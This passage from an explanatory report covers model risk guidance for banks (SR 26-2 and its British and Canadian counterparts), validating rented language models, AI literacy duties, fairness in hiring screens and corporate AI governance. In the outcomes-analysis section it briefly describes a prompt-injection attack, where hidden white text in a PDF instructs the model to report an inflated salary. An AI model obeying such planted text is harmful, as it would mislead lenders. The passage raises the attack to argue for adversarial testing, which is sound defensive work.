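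The agencies kept the idea of effective challenge. For example, a validator who suspects that the credit model undercounts second incomes needs the expertise to show it, enough independence not to suffer if the launch is delayed, and, most of all, the standing to make the developers fix it. JPMorgan's reviewers seem to have lacked that standing or not to have used it.

Validation has three parts, which are easiest to see on an ordinary credit model:

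- **Conceptual soundness.** The validator examines the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. If the bank trained the model on salaried borrowers, the validator asks how it will treat a plumber with irregular earnings.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The validator compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 40 should default. If 70 do, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation.
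- **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff keep checking whether the model still works as customers, products and the economy change.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. In urgent cases they may start earlier if they tell users about the model's limitations and add controls, such as a cap on its use. Banks also commonly keep an inventory of their models, with enough information to judge the risk of each one and of all of them together. The combined risk matters because several models may depend on the same data or assumption and fail at the same time.

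### Where the American guidance stops

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The great majority of American banks fall below that threshold, but a smaller bank may still need the guidance if it uses unusually many or unusually complex models, or if it does business beyond ordinary community banking.

The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". A bank that skips validation therefore breaks no rule, but examiners may act if the unvalidated model causes serious losses.

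The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to a footnote, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI, such as a machine learning model that scores applicants. The footnote also says that a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. Banks are therefore still responsible for managing the risk of generative and agentic AI, but they don't have to use the guidance's method.

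The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would formally invite comment on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. DefenseStorm (2026), a security company that sells to banks, noted in mid-June that it had not arrived. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still called it "planned" on 9 July, and CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), a software vendor's article, could not give a timetable on 6 August. The request doesn't appear to have been published since.

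Examiners have started asking banks about AI without it. They were doing so in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for its members' examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026), so these questions may reach many banks that are too small for SR 26-2.

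On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence" under a September executive order. One of its 16 components extends model risk management. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some of the old principles "may be instructive", but that a bank may adapt how widely, how often and how independently it applies them. The framework sets no expectations for banks, so a bank with a customer service agent has no federal model risk guidance to follow, although its examiner can ask about all 16 components.

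### Britain and Canada

Regulators in two other countries took the opposite approach to scope. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023, and Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions completed a new version of Guideline E-23 in 2025.

| | United States, SR 26-2 | Britain, SS1/23 | Canada, E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 17 April 2026 | 17 May 2024 | 1 May 2027 |
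| Main audience | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Banks with approval to calculate their capital requirements using their own models | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
| What a model produces | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output | Results of any kind |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Covered if it meets the definition | Covered, because the definition includes AI |

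The third row accounts for much of the difference, because a language model that summarises a loan application produces words, which count as a model's output in Britain and Canada. SS1/23 also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rules that affect important decisions, even if the rules aren't models. It says a named senior manager should take overall responsibility for model risk, which links model risk to the personal accountability regime under which TSB's former technology chief was fined.

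Neither document explains how to grade a summary, but both usefully make the bank responsible for finding a way. A British bank in scope, for example, can't leave a language model out of its inventory on the ground that the technology is too new. A bank that operates in Toronto and New York will probably run one programme for both and validate all its language models, including those that SR 26-2 excludes.

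### Can a validator test a language model?

In its 2022 report, the Bank of England's AI forum identified complexity as the main difficulty. AI models take in more data than older models, find more complex relationships in it and may produce text or actions instead of a number. Members recommended a documented sign-off for each new AI application, a complete inventory and regular performance checks. These are standard tools of model risk management, and the forum recommended them before most banks had tried a large language model.

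Suppose the bank rents a language model to read applicants' payslips and bank statements and write a short summary of their income for the loan officer. The bank receives 50,000 applications a year, and any of these summaries could leave out an applicant's second income.

#### Conceptual soundness

A validator can list every input to the credit model and ask why it is there. The language model's supplier discloses little about its training data, and the model's billions of parameters don't correspond to assumptions that anyone could write down and debate. For the models it covers, SR 26-2 accepts that comparison with other models or measures of interpretability may be more practical than a review of the theory. A validator can compare the language model with others, but models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that they are right.

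The validator can still examine the bank's own design, where many errors start. They can check that the prompt makes clear whether child benefit counts as income, and that the software sends every page of a long statement rather than only the first ten. They can also ask whether the job needs a language model at all, since payroll companies could supply the same figures as data.

Undisclosed training data can also make the later tests unreliable. If the validator uses sample documents from the internet, the model may have been trained on them and so do better on them than on real ones. The bank should test with its own recent files, which no supplier has seen.

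#### Outcomes analysis

A bank can check a prediction of default against whether the borrower repaid, though it may wait years to find out and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A summary has no single right answer to check against, because two good summaries may differ in their wording, the order of their facts and the details they leave out.

The usual solution is to break the summary into points that a person can check, such as whether it lists every source of income, whether the amounts are right and whether the model invented anything. This works well for income but much less well for a judgement such as "the applicant's finances look stable". Graders also have to agree, because if two experienced officers disagree about 8% of the summaries, the bank will struggle to tell an error rate of 3% from one of 5%.

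Suppose officers grade 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that the test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

When a test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of tests. At a 1% error rate, 50,000 applications a year would produce 500 wrong summaries, even though the test found none. The limit rises with each error the officers find.

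| Errors found in 300 tests | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong summaries a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | About 500 |
| 1 | 1.6% | About 800 |
| 2 | 2.1% | About 1,000 |
| 3 | 2.6% | About 1,300 |

These limits apply to the whole mix of applications, and only if next year's applications resemble this year's. Suppose six of the 300 applicants were self-employed, the group whose income is hardest to read. If there were no errors among those six, the error rate for self-employed people could still plausibly be as high as 39%. To lower that limit to 1%, the bank would have to test 300 files from self-employed applicants without finding an error.

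A random sample of old files also does not cover people who set out to deceive the model. An applicant might hide a line of white text in a PDF that instructs the model to report a salary of $200,000. If none of the 300 files contained such a trick, the bank cannot estimate from the test how often it would work. The bank needs specialists to attack the system, and their success rate is a different kind of evidence because it depends on how hard they tried.

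#### Ongoing monitoring

A credit model normally stays the same until the bank changes it, though the conditions in which it is used change. When a bank rents a language model, the supplier can change the model too. If the supplier replaces it in March, the clean test results from January are for a model the bank no longer uses.

At ten minutes a file, grading 300 income summaries takes 50 hours, so four new versions a year mean 200 hours of grading. A bank can manage that for one tool, but less easily for 60, particularly as validators are scarce. Grading only the files on which the old and new versions differ, as the manufacturer could with its invoices, would save much of the time.

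The bank could also monitor, at almost no cost, how often loan officers correct the summaries. It would still need a graded sample, because a fall in corrections may mean only that the officers have stopped opening the payslips.

#### Use beyond the tested purpose

SR 26-2 recognises that even a sound model carries high risk if people misapply it. A credit model is partly protected against this because it accepts only certain inputs and returns only a score, whereas users can ask a language model anything. A loan officer who likes the income summaries may paste in a company's accounts, or ask whether to approve the loan. The answer will look as polished as the summaries, but the 300 tests do not measure its accuracy.

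Validation can't solve this, because nobody can test every question that employees might ask. The bank could instead restrict the tool, using software that sends it only payslips and statements, displays only a fixed set of income fields and has no box for typing questions. The OCC's examiner framework starts from a similar idea. Before launch, a bank may record what the system is and isn't for, which data it may use and when a person must step in. Restricting the tool makes it less useful, but the bank has evidence only about the restricted version.

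### Models that belong to a supplier

Banks bought credit scores and fraud models from suppliers long before they rented language models, and suppliers have always kept some details secret. SR 26-2 applies the same principles to bought models as to those built in-house. The bank, or an outside expert it hires, should understand the model's design and development data as far as possible, compare its output with real results and document any customisation. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor points out that a bank still bears the risk of a model it outsources. SR 11-7 had advised banks to plan for a supplier's model becoming unavailable, and that advice is also sound for anyone who rents a language model.

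Effective challenge is the part of model risk management that rented language models fit worst. A validator is supposed to be able to change the model, or get its developers to change it. The validator at a mid-sized bank can rewrite the prompt, narrow the use or refuse to approve the tool, but can't make a large AI company retrain a model that misreads payslips. The validator's main power is therefore to refuse approval, which has little effect unless senior managers accept the decision.

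A supplier's own test results help only a little. Even accurate results may come from different documents, a different prompt or an earlier version of the model. The bank could reasonably use them to choose which models to try, then test those models on its own 300 files before relying on one.

### Sensible caution, or a gap where the risk is growing?

Defenders of the exclusion argue that regulators would have been foolish to prescribe a fixed method for technology that changes every few months. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reads the exclusion as a sign that definitive guidance would be impractical, but stresses that banks must still address the risks. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), from an industry body for open-source software in finance, calls it an opening for consultation rather than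 a retreat. The article appeared in May, and its reading is less convincing after months without a consultation. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is unconcerned by the exclusion, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have usable tools.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many of the hardest questions themselves, especially about agents. It cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though the increase is so large mainly because there was little generative AI in 2021. State attorneys general raised the matter with Congress in September. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*,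 they want lawmakers to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had excluded agents from their guidance that year.

The OCC has supplied some of the critics' best evidence. According to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC wrote in the spring that banks may consider using more generative and agentic AI "for material financial decisions", and acknowledged that the industry's approaches to validation were still evolving. So the regulator saw that banks might use the technology for important decisions before anyone had settled how to test it. By October, regulators more broadly were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

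Caution is a good reason to avoid prescribing detailed tests, but a weaker reason to exclude generative AI from principles as general as effective challenge and monitoring, especially in guidance that nobody can enforce. The agencies' best reply would be that banks tend to treat guidance as binding whatever its legal status. If the guidance had covered language models, validators might have refused every tool whose supplier wouldn't describe its training data, which could have been nearly all of them.

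The exclusion also lets a bank move a decision outside SR 26-2 by choosing a technology that is harder to test. If the bank replaces its credit model with a language model that reads the file and returns a score, SR 26-2 no longer covers the decision, even though the applicant still gets 540 and is still refused the loan. The OCC's November framework avoids this with a much better test, which would also have worked in April. It suggests that banks classify a use by its consequences, how much autonomy they give the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

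### Does the method suit other companies?

The pump manufacturer has no bank examiner or validation department, and an invoice reader would not justify creating one. But parts of model risk management would suit it better than they suit a bank. An invoice has a correct total, so outcomes analysis does not require agreement on what counts as a good output, as it would for a summary. At five minutes each, checking 300 invoices takes 25 hours. Mistakes also surface within weeks, whereas a bad loan may take years to show. Suppliers will complain if they are underpaid, though they may not report an overpayment.

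Materiality is probably the most useful idea to borrow. A manufacturer with 40 AI uses can't test them all properly, and it doesn't need to. The invoice reader has high exposure because $100 million a year passes through it. A tool that ranks job applicants handles no money, but it needs careful testing because of its purpose. The tool that drafts the staff newsletter only needs to be on the list. SR 26-2 defines model risk by its financial consequences, so a company that copied this definition might wrongly treat the hiring tool as low-risk.

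Independence is harder to arrange in a company with two data specialists, where the person who checks the invoice reader may work beside the person who built it. SR 26-2 is flexible on this point because its test for validation is rigour, rather than position on the organisation chart. The two specialists could check each other's work, or the company could pay an outsider to validate its few most important systems. Internal auditors are a worse choice because they would later have to judge the quality of the validation.

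A bank's validator also has some influence in an argument with a sales director, because an examiner will ask awkward questions. The manufacturer's validator has no examiner to point to, so a failed test is unlikely to stop a launch unless the chief executive has agreed beforehand that it will.

Model risk management works best where a company makes the same kind of decision many times and can later check whether it was right, as with demand forecasts, fraud alerts or invoice amounts. It works poorly where each task is different, such as when a consultant uses a chatbot for a client's strategy one day and a tender the next. A validator then has no set of similar answers to sample, so the company has to depend on the consultant's ability to judge each one.

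## What skills in data ethics and model risk do companies need?

Like the consultant, most office workers who use AI have to judge its answers alone, so companies need this skill in many more people than the few specialists who test models. COSO warns that "assigning ownership without capability invites failure" in its 2026 guidance, which applies its principle on competence to generative AI.

COSO wants training to match each person's role. Most staff need to know what the company allows and when to report a problem. Developers need to write secure prompts, reduce bias and control changes, and managers need to interpret performance figures. COSO also suggests recruiting people who understand AI into audit, compliance and risk teams.

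The table applies this to six roles at the pump manufacturer, with a way to check each skill in practice.

| Role | What the person must be able to do | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Verify an answer, recognise a task the tool isn't approved for, and report mistakes | Ask a buyer to find an invented discount in a contract summary |
| Reviewer | Judge the original evidence and overrule the AI | Plant known errors in the queue |
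| Control owner | Read error figures, change the settings and switch the system off | Run a drill in which the error rate triples overnight |
| Model validator | Design tests, explain the results and refuse approval | Pay an outsider to repeat one validation |
| Internal auditor | Test the controls, and know when to hire an expert | Hand over a log with one approval missing |
| Director | Ask which AI use could do the most harm, and notice when the answer contains no evidence | Present an accuracy figure without its test conditions and see whether anyone asks |

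In 2022, members of the Bank of England forum thought second-line staff needed training to recognise and overrule wrong outputs. They also doubted that a model risk team could be expert in every kind of AI risk, and suggested sharing the work with data, cyber, IT and compliance specialists. They expected internal auditors to need outside help for some years. They recommended a small set of standard measures for executives, because someone responsible for many models can't interpret different figures for each one.

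Skills are of little use if the company rewards people for ignoring them. COSO suggests setting performance objectives for accuracy, safety and compliance as well as for how much staff use AI. For example, a head of purchasing whose bonus depends only on the share of invoices processed without human involvement has an incentive not to examine the error figures.

### The EU's duty on AI literacy

The European Union has made some of this training compulsory. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has applied to companies that provide or use AI systems, whatever their size or industry. It covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems, and contractors as well as employees. The manufacturer has to comply if it has a plant in Germany whose buyers use a chatbot.

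The AI literacy duty is now weaker. Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that companies originally had to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures to "support the development" of it. Under the new text, they don't have to guarantee any particular person's level. They must still consider what their staff already know, how they will use the AI and whom it will affect.

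The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, says in its guidance *AI literacy* that a company doesn't need certificates, standard courses or an AI officer to comply. It still recommends keeping training records, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

Interface proposes three levels of training. Everyone would learn the basic risks and whom to tell about them. People who need a particular AI system for their work would also learn how it fails and how to check its output. Those who operate or oversee high-risk systems would have to show that they can recognise a malfunction and intervene, and the company would reassess them at least once a year. This is a sensible reading of the law because it bases training on what people do with AI rather than on their seniority. A junior recruiter who uses a screening tool would need more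 training than a finance director who occasionally asks a chatbot to shorten an email.

### A hiring decision that testing cannot settle

Data ethics means judging whether a use of data or AI is fair and justified to the people it affects, beyond whether it is lawful. Testing helps with this judgement but often can't settle it, even when the model makes no mistakes.

Suppose the manufacturer uses AI to choose which applicants for machine operator jobs get an interview. It has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 50 are qualified. A perfectly accurate model selects all the qualified applicants and no others, so its error rates are zero for both groups. But it selects 80% of group A and 50% of group B, which gives a selection ratio of 0.625 (50% divided by 80%).

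Under guidelines from 1978, American regulators have generally treated a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence that a hiring practice had an adverse impact on the group with the lower selection rate. A model that makes no errors can fail this test. A coin toss would pass easily because it selects about half of each group.

The manufacturer could respond in several ways. The last two rows rest on invented assumptions. In one, a lower bar lets through half of the unqualified applicants in each group. In the other, "qualified" has meant having three years of factory experience, and a four-week course would enable 5 more people in group A and 20 more in group B to do the job.

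| Response | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the screen | 80 | 50 | 0.63 | The gap remains |
| Lower the bar for group B only | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 14 unqualified people get interviews |
| Raise the bar for group A only | 62 | 50 | 0.81 | 18 qualified people lose interviews |
| Lower the bar for everyone | 90 | 75 | 0.83 | 35 unqualified people get interviews |
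| Replace the experience rule with a course | 85 | 70 | 0.82 | The company pays for training |

American law rules out separate bars for each group in hiring and other employment decisions: since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has banned employers from using different cut-off scores according to race, sex, colour, religion or national origin. The company can still choose any of the other three responses, but no accuracy test can rank them.

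The most important judgement is what "qualified" means. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that any hiring screen should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. If local factories rarely hired people from group B, the three-year rule carries that disadvantage into new hiring decisions, even when a model applies the rule without error.

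The manufacturer can answer part of this with data, by checking whether operators with three years' experience make fewer mistakes than newer ones who took the course. If they don't, the rule has little to justify it. If they make slightly fewer, someone has to decide whether the difference is worth excluding 20 people from group B who could have learned the job. More data would give a better estimate of the difference, but would not show how much unfairness it justifies.

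### Who decides, and what they record

The Bank of England forum's members observed that choosing between definitions of fairness is often a business decision, and that businesses tend to have clearer ideas about fair processes than about fair outcomes. The manufacturer's data specialist might therefore choose equal error rates as its definition of fairness simply because the software reports them, and nobody else would realise that the company had made a choice.

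The production manager should describe what an operator does, and the data specialist should supply the figures for each option. An employment lawyer can rule out the unlawful options. Somebody outside the hiring department should argue the applicants' side, since people who want the vacancies filled have an interest in the easiest answer. Then a named executive, probably the head of human resources, should decide. If the screen came from a supplier, that executive also needs to ask how the supplier defined fairness, because the two companies may define it differently.

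They would still have to make the decision even if race and sex were removed from the data. The forum's members thought it unrealistic to list every feature that a model should ignore, because other features can act as proxies. For example, a postcode may reveal a good deal about an applicant's ethnicity.

A page or two is enough for the record, if it includes:

- the definition of "qualified" and the evidence that the job requires it
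- the selection and error rates for each group, with the number of applicants
- the options that the company considered, and the reasons for rejecting them
- any objections, and who made them
- the name of the person who decided, and a date or result that would reopen the decision.

The reasons for rejecting an option matter most later. If an applicant sues in two years, the model's accuracy won't explain why the company chose the three-year rule over a four-week course.

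### The end of the four-fifths guideline

The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the 1978 employee selection guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, confirms in *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) that the commission approved a final rule. The federal government's personnel agency, OPM, had already removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations after a Justice Department opinion in June called them unlawful and unconstitutional.

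Title VII has not changed. Private applicants and state agencies can still sue over a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, as The National Law Review points out, and the employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The manufacturer therefore still faces the same legal risk, without the convenient line that warned of it.

The company also has to be careful about how it uses the figures. On the day of the vote, the EEOC ended a 60-year-old requirement for large companies to report their workers' race and sex. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, considers such data unlawful to use as soon as it motivates a decision "in whole or in part". Lucas was talking about hiring and promotion targets, and it isn't clear what else her argument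 covers. It would clearly cover raising group B's scores. Dropping the experience rule for everyone, because evidence shows that the job doesn't require experience, is much easier to defend. A sensible company would let only its lawyers and a few human resources staff see the group figures, and would record the job-related reason for any change.

### What model risk skills add

Someone also has to work out whether the gap in the hiring figures could be due to chance, which an executive can't tell from the ratio of selection rates alone. In the example, a gap as large as 80 against 50 would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times if the model treated the groups alike. With only ten applicants in each group, selecting eight and five gives the same ratio of 0.625, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time.

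Accuracy figures can mislead even more. Suppose a supplier advertises a screen as 95% accurate, and 50 of the manufacturer's next 1,000 applicants are suitable. A program that rejected everyone would also be 95% accurate. A better screen might select 45 of the 50, but also 5% of the 950 unsuitable applicants, or about 48 people, so more than half of its choices would be wrong. A manager can discover this with little mathematics, but needs to ask how many of the selected people were suitable and how many suitable people the screen rejected.

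Designing a test takes more skill. The manufacturer knows how well its past recruits performed but not how the people it turned down would have performed, so a test on past recruits can't find good applicants whom the screen would reject. A validator would notice this and have staff interview a random sample of rejected applicants, without telling the interviewers what the model decided. If 3 of 60 were suitable, the best estimate would be that 45 of 900 rejected applicants were suitable, though the true number could be from about 9 to 125.

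A recruiter might also start using the operator screen to choose supervisors, which nobody has tested it for. The recruiter knows about this new use on the first day, but the validator may not hear about it for months. Companies therefore have a strong reason to teach ordinary users what each tool is for, as well as how to use it.

Validators need to be able to explain why they are refusing approval in terms that a sales or personnel director can't easily dismiss, such as "this screen would reject about 45 good applicants a year". They also need enough rank to refuse, because a validator who reports to the director whose project is late may not get the chance to explain.

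### The supply of people

Most evidence on the supply of these skills comes from organisations with a commercial interest in the subject. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which offers training and certificates in AI governance, surveyed more than 670 people for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. Only 1.5% thought their organisation would need no more AI governance staff in the next year, while 23.5% said finding qualified people was a problem. The respondents mostly work in the field, which may make them more likely to say their organisation needs more staff.

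Pay is better evidence of a shortage because employers have to spend the money. In the IAPP's salary survey for 2025–26, the median salary was $123,000 for people who worked only in privacy, $151,800 for those who worked only in AI governance, and $169,700 for those who did both. Some of the difference may reflect seniority or location, but the last figure suggests that employers value people who can combine AI governance with an older specialism.

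Specialist hiring was still uncommon in mid-2024, when the consultancy McKinsey ran the survey reported in *The state of AI* (2025). Among respondents at organisations using AI, 13% said their employer had hired AI compliance specialists in the past year, and 6% said it had hired AI ethics specialists. Responsibility was often held at a much more senior level, with 28% saying that their chief executive oversaw AI governance. A chief executive can stop a bad project but is unlikely to read its test results, so someone less senior still needs skills in data ethics and model risk.

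Employers seem to prefer training their existing staff. Interface cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 77% of employers planned to retrain workers for AI. The British government, with Google, Microsoft and IBM, aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. People who finish its short courses earn a digital badge.

It is mostly unknown whether such courses improve anyone's judgement. Interface cites a 2024 review which found that the existing validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public rather than for workers. Interface therefore advises against certificates until better tests exist. This advice is right, because a certificate based on attendance would give a company false confidence in its reviewers.

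### Can training fix a bad review task?

In the trial in Pakistan, errors planted in ChatGPT's advice lowered physicians' scores even though all had completed 20 hours of AI training. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it clearly wasn't enough. Practice with a system that makes mistakes may work better than lectures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated industrial plant with computer advice. Those who had seen the advice go wrong during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. A company could copy this cheaply by including real AI mistakes in its courses.

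Some review tasks are impossible, however well trained the reviewer is. A recruiter who sees one application at a time can't notice a selection ratio of 0.625, because it can only be calculated from many applications. A reviewer with 14 seconds per decision can't read a contract. Training them for these tasks wastes their time and, worse, lets the company blame them when something goes wrong.

Before paying for training, a company can test its best expert on the task. If the expert catches only 9 of 20 planted errors at the normal pace but 18 when given three minutes for each case, the pace is the problem, and the company should send fewer cases to review. If the expert catches 18 at the normal pace and the other reviewers catch 9, training is probably worth the money. If the expert fails even with plenty of time, the reviewers need different evidence, or the company should not rely on review.

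### Can ethics staff change a decision?

Critics of corporate ethics roles argue that the people in them can advise but not decide. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention for ethics while their colleagues were trying to launch products. Their results were hard to measure in companies that reward measurable ones, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem could also put their careers at risk. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its entire ethics and society team, the newsletter Platformer reported, but kept a separate office for responsible AI.

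This evidence comes from technology companies, whose business depends on launching products. A manufacturer that buys software to screen job applicants has less at stake in any one tool and can more easily drop it. But an ethics adviser there who reports to the head of human resources will still find it hard to oppose that person's favourite project.

Giving the adviser a veto would solve this, but the adviser doesn't have to fill the vacancies and so could refuse everything. It would be better to let the adviser delay a launch until the responsible executive has answered the objection in writing, and send the exchange to the board if the answer is poor. The executive would still make the decision but could no longer ignore the adviser. Nobody seems to have measured how often such a power changes decisions, but a company that adopts it could at least count the launches delayed, altered or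 stopped as a result.

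## Who coordinates AI risk inside a company, and how common is it?

A company may have to settle several objections before it launches an AI system, including an ethics adviser's. Lawyers, security staff and buyers look for different risks, and some risks fall outside all three roles, so somebody has to combine their findings and decide.

### A customer-service assistant in seven departments

Suppose a bank rents an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about cards, fees and overdrafts. It can also refund a fee of up to $50. Seven departments have a reason to look at it.

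| Department | What it checks | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Waiting times, and the share of chats that end without staff | Customers who gave up |
| Legal | Whether a wrong answer could bind the bank | Answers to questions the lawyers didn't try |
| Privacy | Which data the supplier receives, and when it deletes them | Whether the answers are right |
| Security | Whether a stranger could get at someone's account | Refunds to customers who don't qualify for them |
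| Procurement | The price and the contract terms | How staff use the assistant after the bank signs |
| Risk | The error rate, and whether the bank can accept it | Changes after the review |
| Internal audit | Whether the controls worked | Faults in the months before the audit |

All seven could do their jobs properly and still leave gaps. The privacy team might have the supplier delete chats after 30 days to protect customers. But if a customer complains after 60 days that the assistant promised a refund, the lawyers can't check what it wrote, and the auditors have no chats to test. Or the supplier might email notice of a new model to the buyer who negotiated the contract, who files it without telling the risk team, so the team never repeats its tests.

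The hardest gap to spot is one where the assistant answers correctly. For example, a customer writes that they have lost their job and asks what an overdraft costs. The assistant gives the right fee, and customer service counts the chat as a success because it ended without involving staff. But nobody has told the customer about the team that helps people in financial difficulty.

Other gaps develop slowly. Bennett Jones' *Boards Must Oversee AI Risk*, a law firm's guide, describes a hypothetical bank that builds hundreds of workflows on one supplier's agent platform over 12 to 18 months. When the supplier raises its price, the bank finds that leaving would mean rewriting the workflows, retesting the safety controls and retraining staff. The buyers may have negotiated a good first contract, but other teams then made the bank dependent on the supplier one workflow at a time.

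Some companies leave the coordination of AI risk entirely to an existing department. Spink and Davis (2025), in *Designing AI Governance Structures*, cite an IAPP survey in which the most common choices were privacy (22%), legal and compliance (22%), IT (17%) and data governance (10%). They argue that none of these can govern AI alone, and that IT has a possible conflict of interest because it may be judging systems it installed. Banks have the most practice at this, but *Op Risk Benchmarking* (Osborn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 they were still deciding where AI risk belongs.

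### Who can approve a use?

Companies that create something new mostly choose among three arrangements, or mix them.

| Arrangement | Who approves the bank's assistant | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central AI office | An executive, such as a chief AI officer, whose staff review every use | The same standards everywhere | A queue that grows with AI use |
| Cross-functional committee | Members from legal, privacy, security, risk and the business, under a senior chair | Members hear each other's conditions | Slow meetings, and nobody in particular to blame |
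| Business units within central rules | A central body, because the assistant deals with customers; the unit itself could approve a tool that summarises meetings | Fast decisions by people who know the work | Units may understate the risk |

A committee would probably have noticed the clash over deleted chats, because the privacy officer and the auditor would both have sat on it. It would have been less likely to notice the customer who lost their job, unless one member's role was to represent customers.

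The drug company AstraZeneca combines formal and informal bodies, according to Spink and Davis. Its AI Resolution Board reviews and approves high-risk uses, and a separate consultancy service advises project teams. This division is good because people are more willing to ask awkward questions of an adviser who can't reject their project.

Spink and Davis work at the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute, which advises organisations on AI. They recommend that most companies, especially those investing heavily in AI, start by giving central authority to a dedicated body, then move its work into ordinary management as staff gain experience. They cite a 2024 review by ASIC, Australia's financial markets regulator, of 624 AI uses at 23 firms. The more mature firms had central arrangements and clear ownership, while the less mature ones generally left AI to existing, decentralised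 processes. But ASIC treated these arrangements as signs of maturity, so the review can't show that they made the firms' AI safer.

An executive can be responsible for AI without having authority over it. IBM (2026) reported in November that chief AI officers can see where AI is working across their companies but that few control the investment decisions. In June, two-thirds of the technology chiefs surveyed by IBM (2026) said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM sells AI and the software to govern it, so it benefits when executives feel they lack control. Still, a central office that can't block a project's funding or launch can only advise.

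The pump manufacturer needs much less. One executive could decide, with help from a lawyer, the IT manager and someone from the department that wants the tool.

### Who can stop a use, and how does a dispute reach the board?

Corporate Compliance Insights' *Responsible AI Governance Starts With Ownership* argues that what matters is who has authority to decide "at the moment risk appears". That moment may well be outside office hours. If the bank's assistant starts refunding $50 to anyone who asks on a Saturday, the duty manager in customer service and the on-call security and risk staff should each be able to switch it off alone. Switching it back on should require both its owner and someone from risk who has seen the fix, because a premature restart could repeat the loss, while an unnecessary stop means longer queues for a weekend.

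Disagreements are harder than emergencies. Suppose the risk team finds that 3% of the assistant's answers about overdrafts are wrong and wants it to stop giving them. The head of customer service replies that human staff are no better. The bank could settle this in stages:

1. The two sides grade a sample of staff answers in the same way, which may end the argument.
2. If they still disagree after a week, the executive who chairs the AI committee decides and writes down the reasons.
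3. If the chief risk officer still objects, the dispute goes to the board's risk committee, and staff answer overdraft questions until it decides.

The board should decide whether 3% is acceptable, because that is a question of risk appetite, but it shouldn't have to work out whether 3% is the true figure.

Few disputes should reach the board, so it also needs regular reports. In *AI Governance Operating Model*, Carney and Davis (2026) suggest that these cover current AI uses, the main risks and the state of their controls, monitoring results and the AI committee's work. They also want one senior person to be accountable for AI governance as a whole. A count of rejected proposals and overruled objections would also be useful in the reports. If the committee has approved 100 proposals and rejected none, directors should ask whether its members are reading the proposals.

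### DBS and the MindForge handbook

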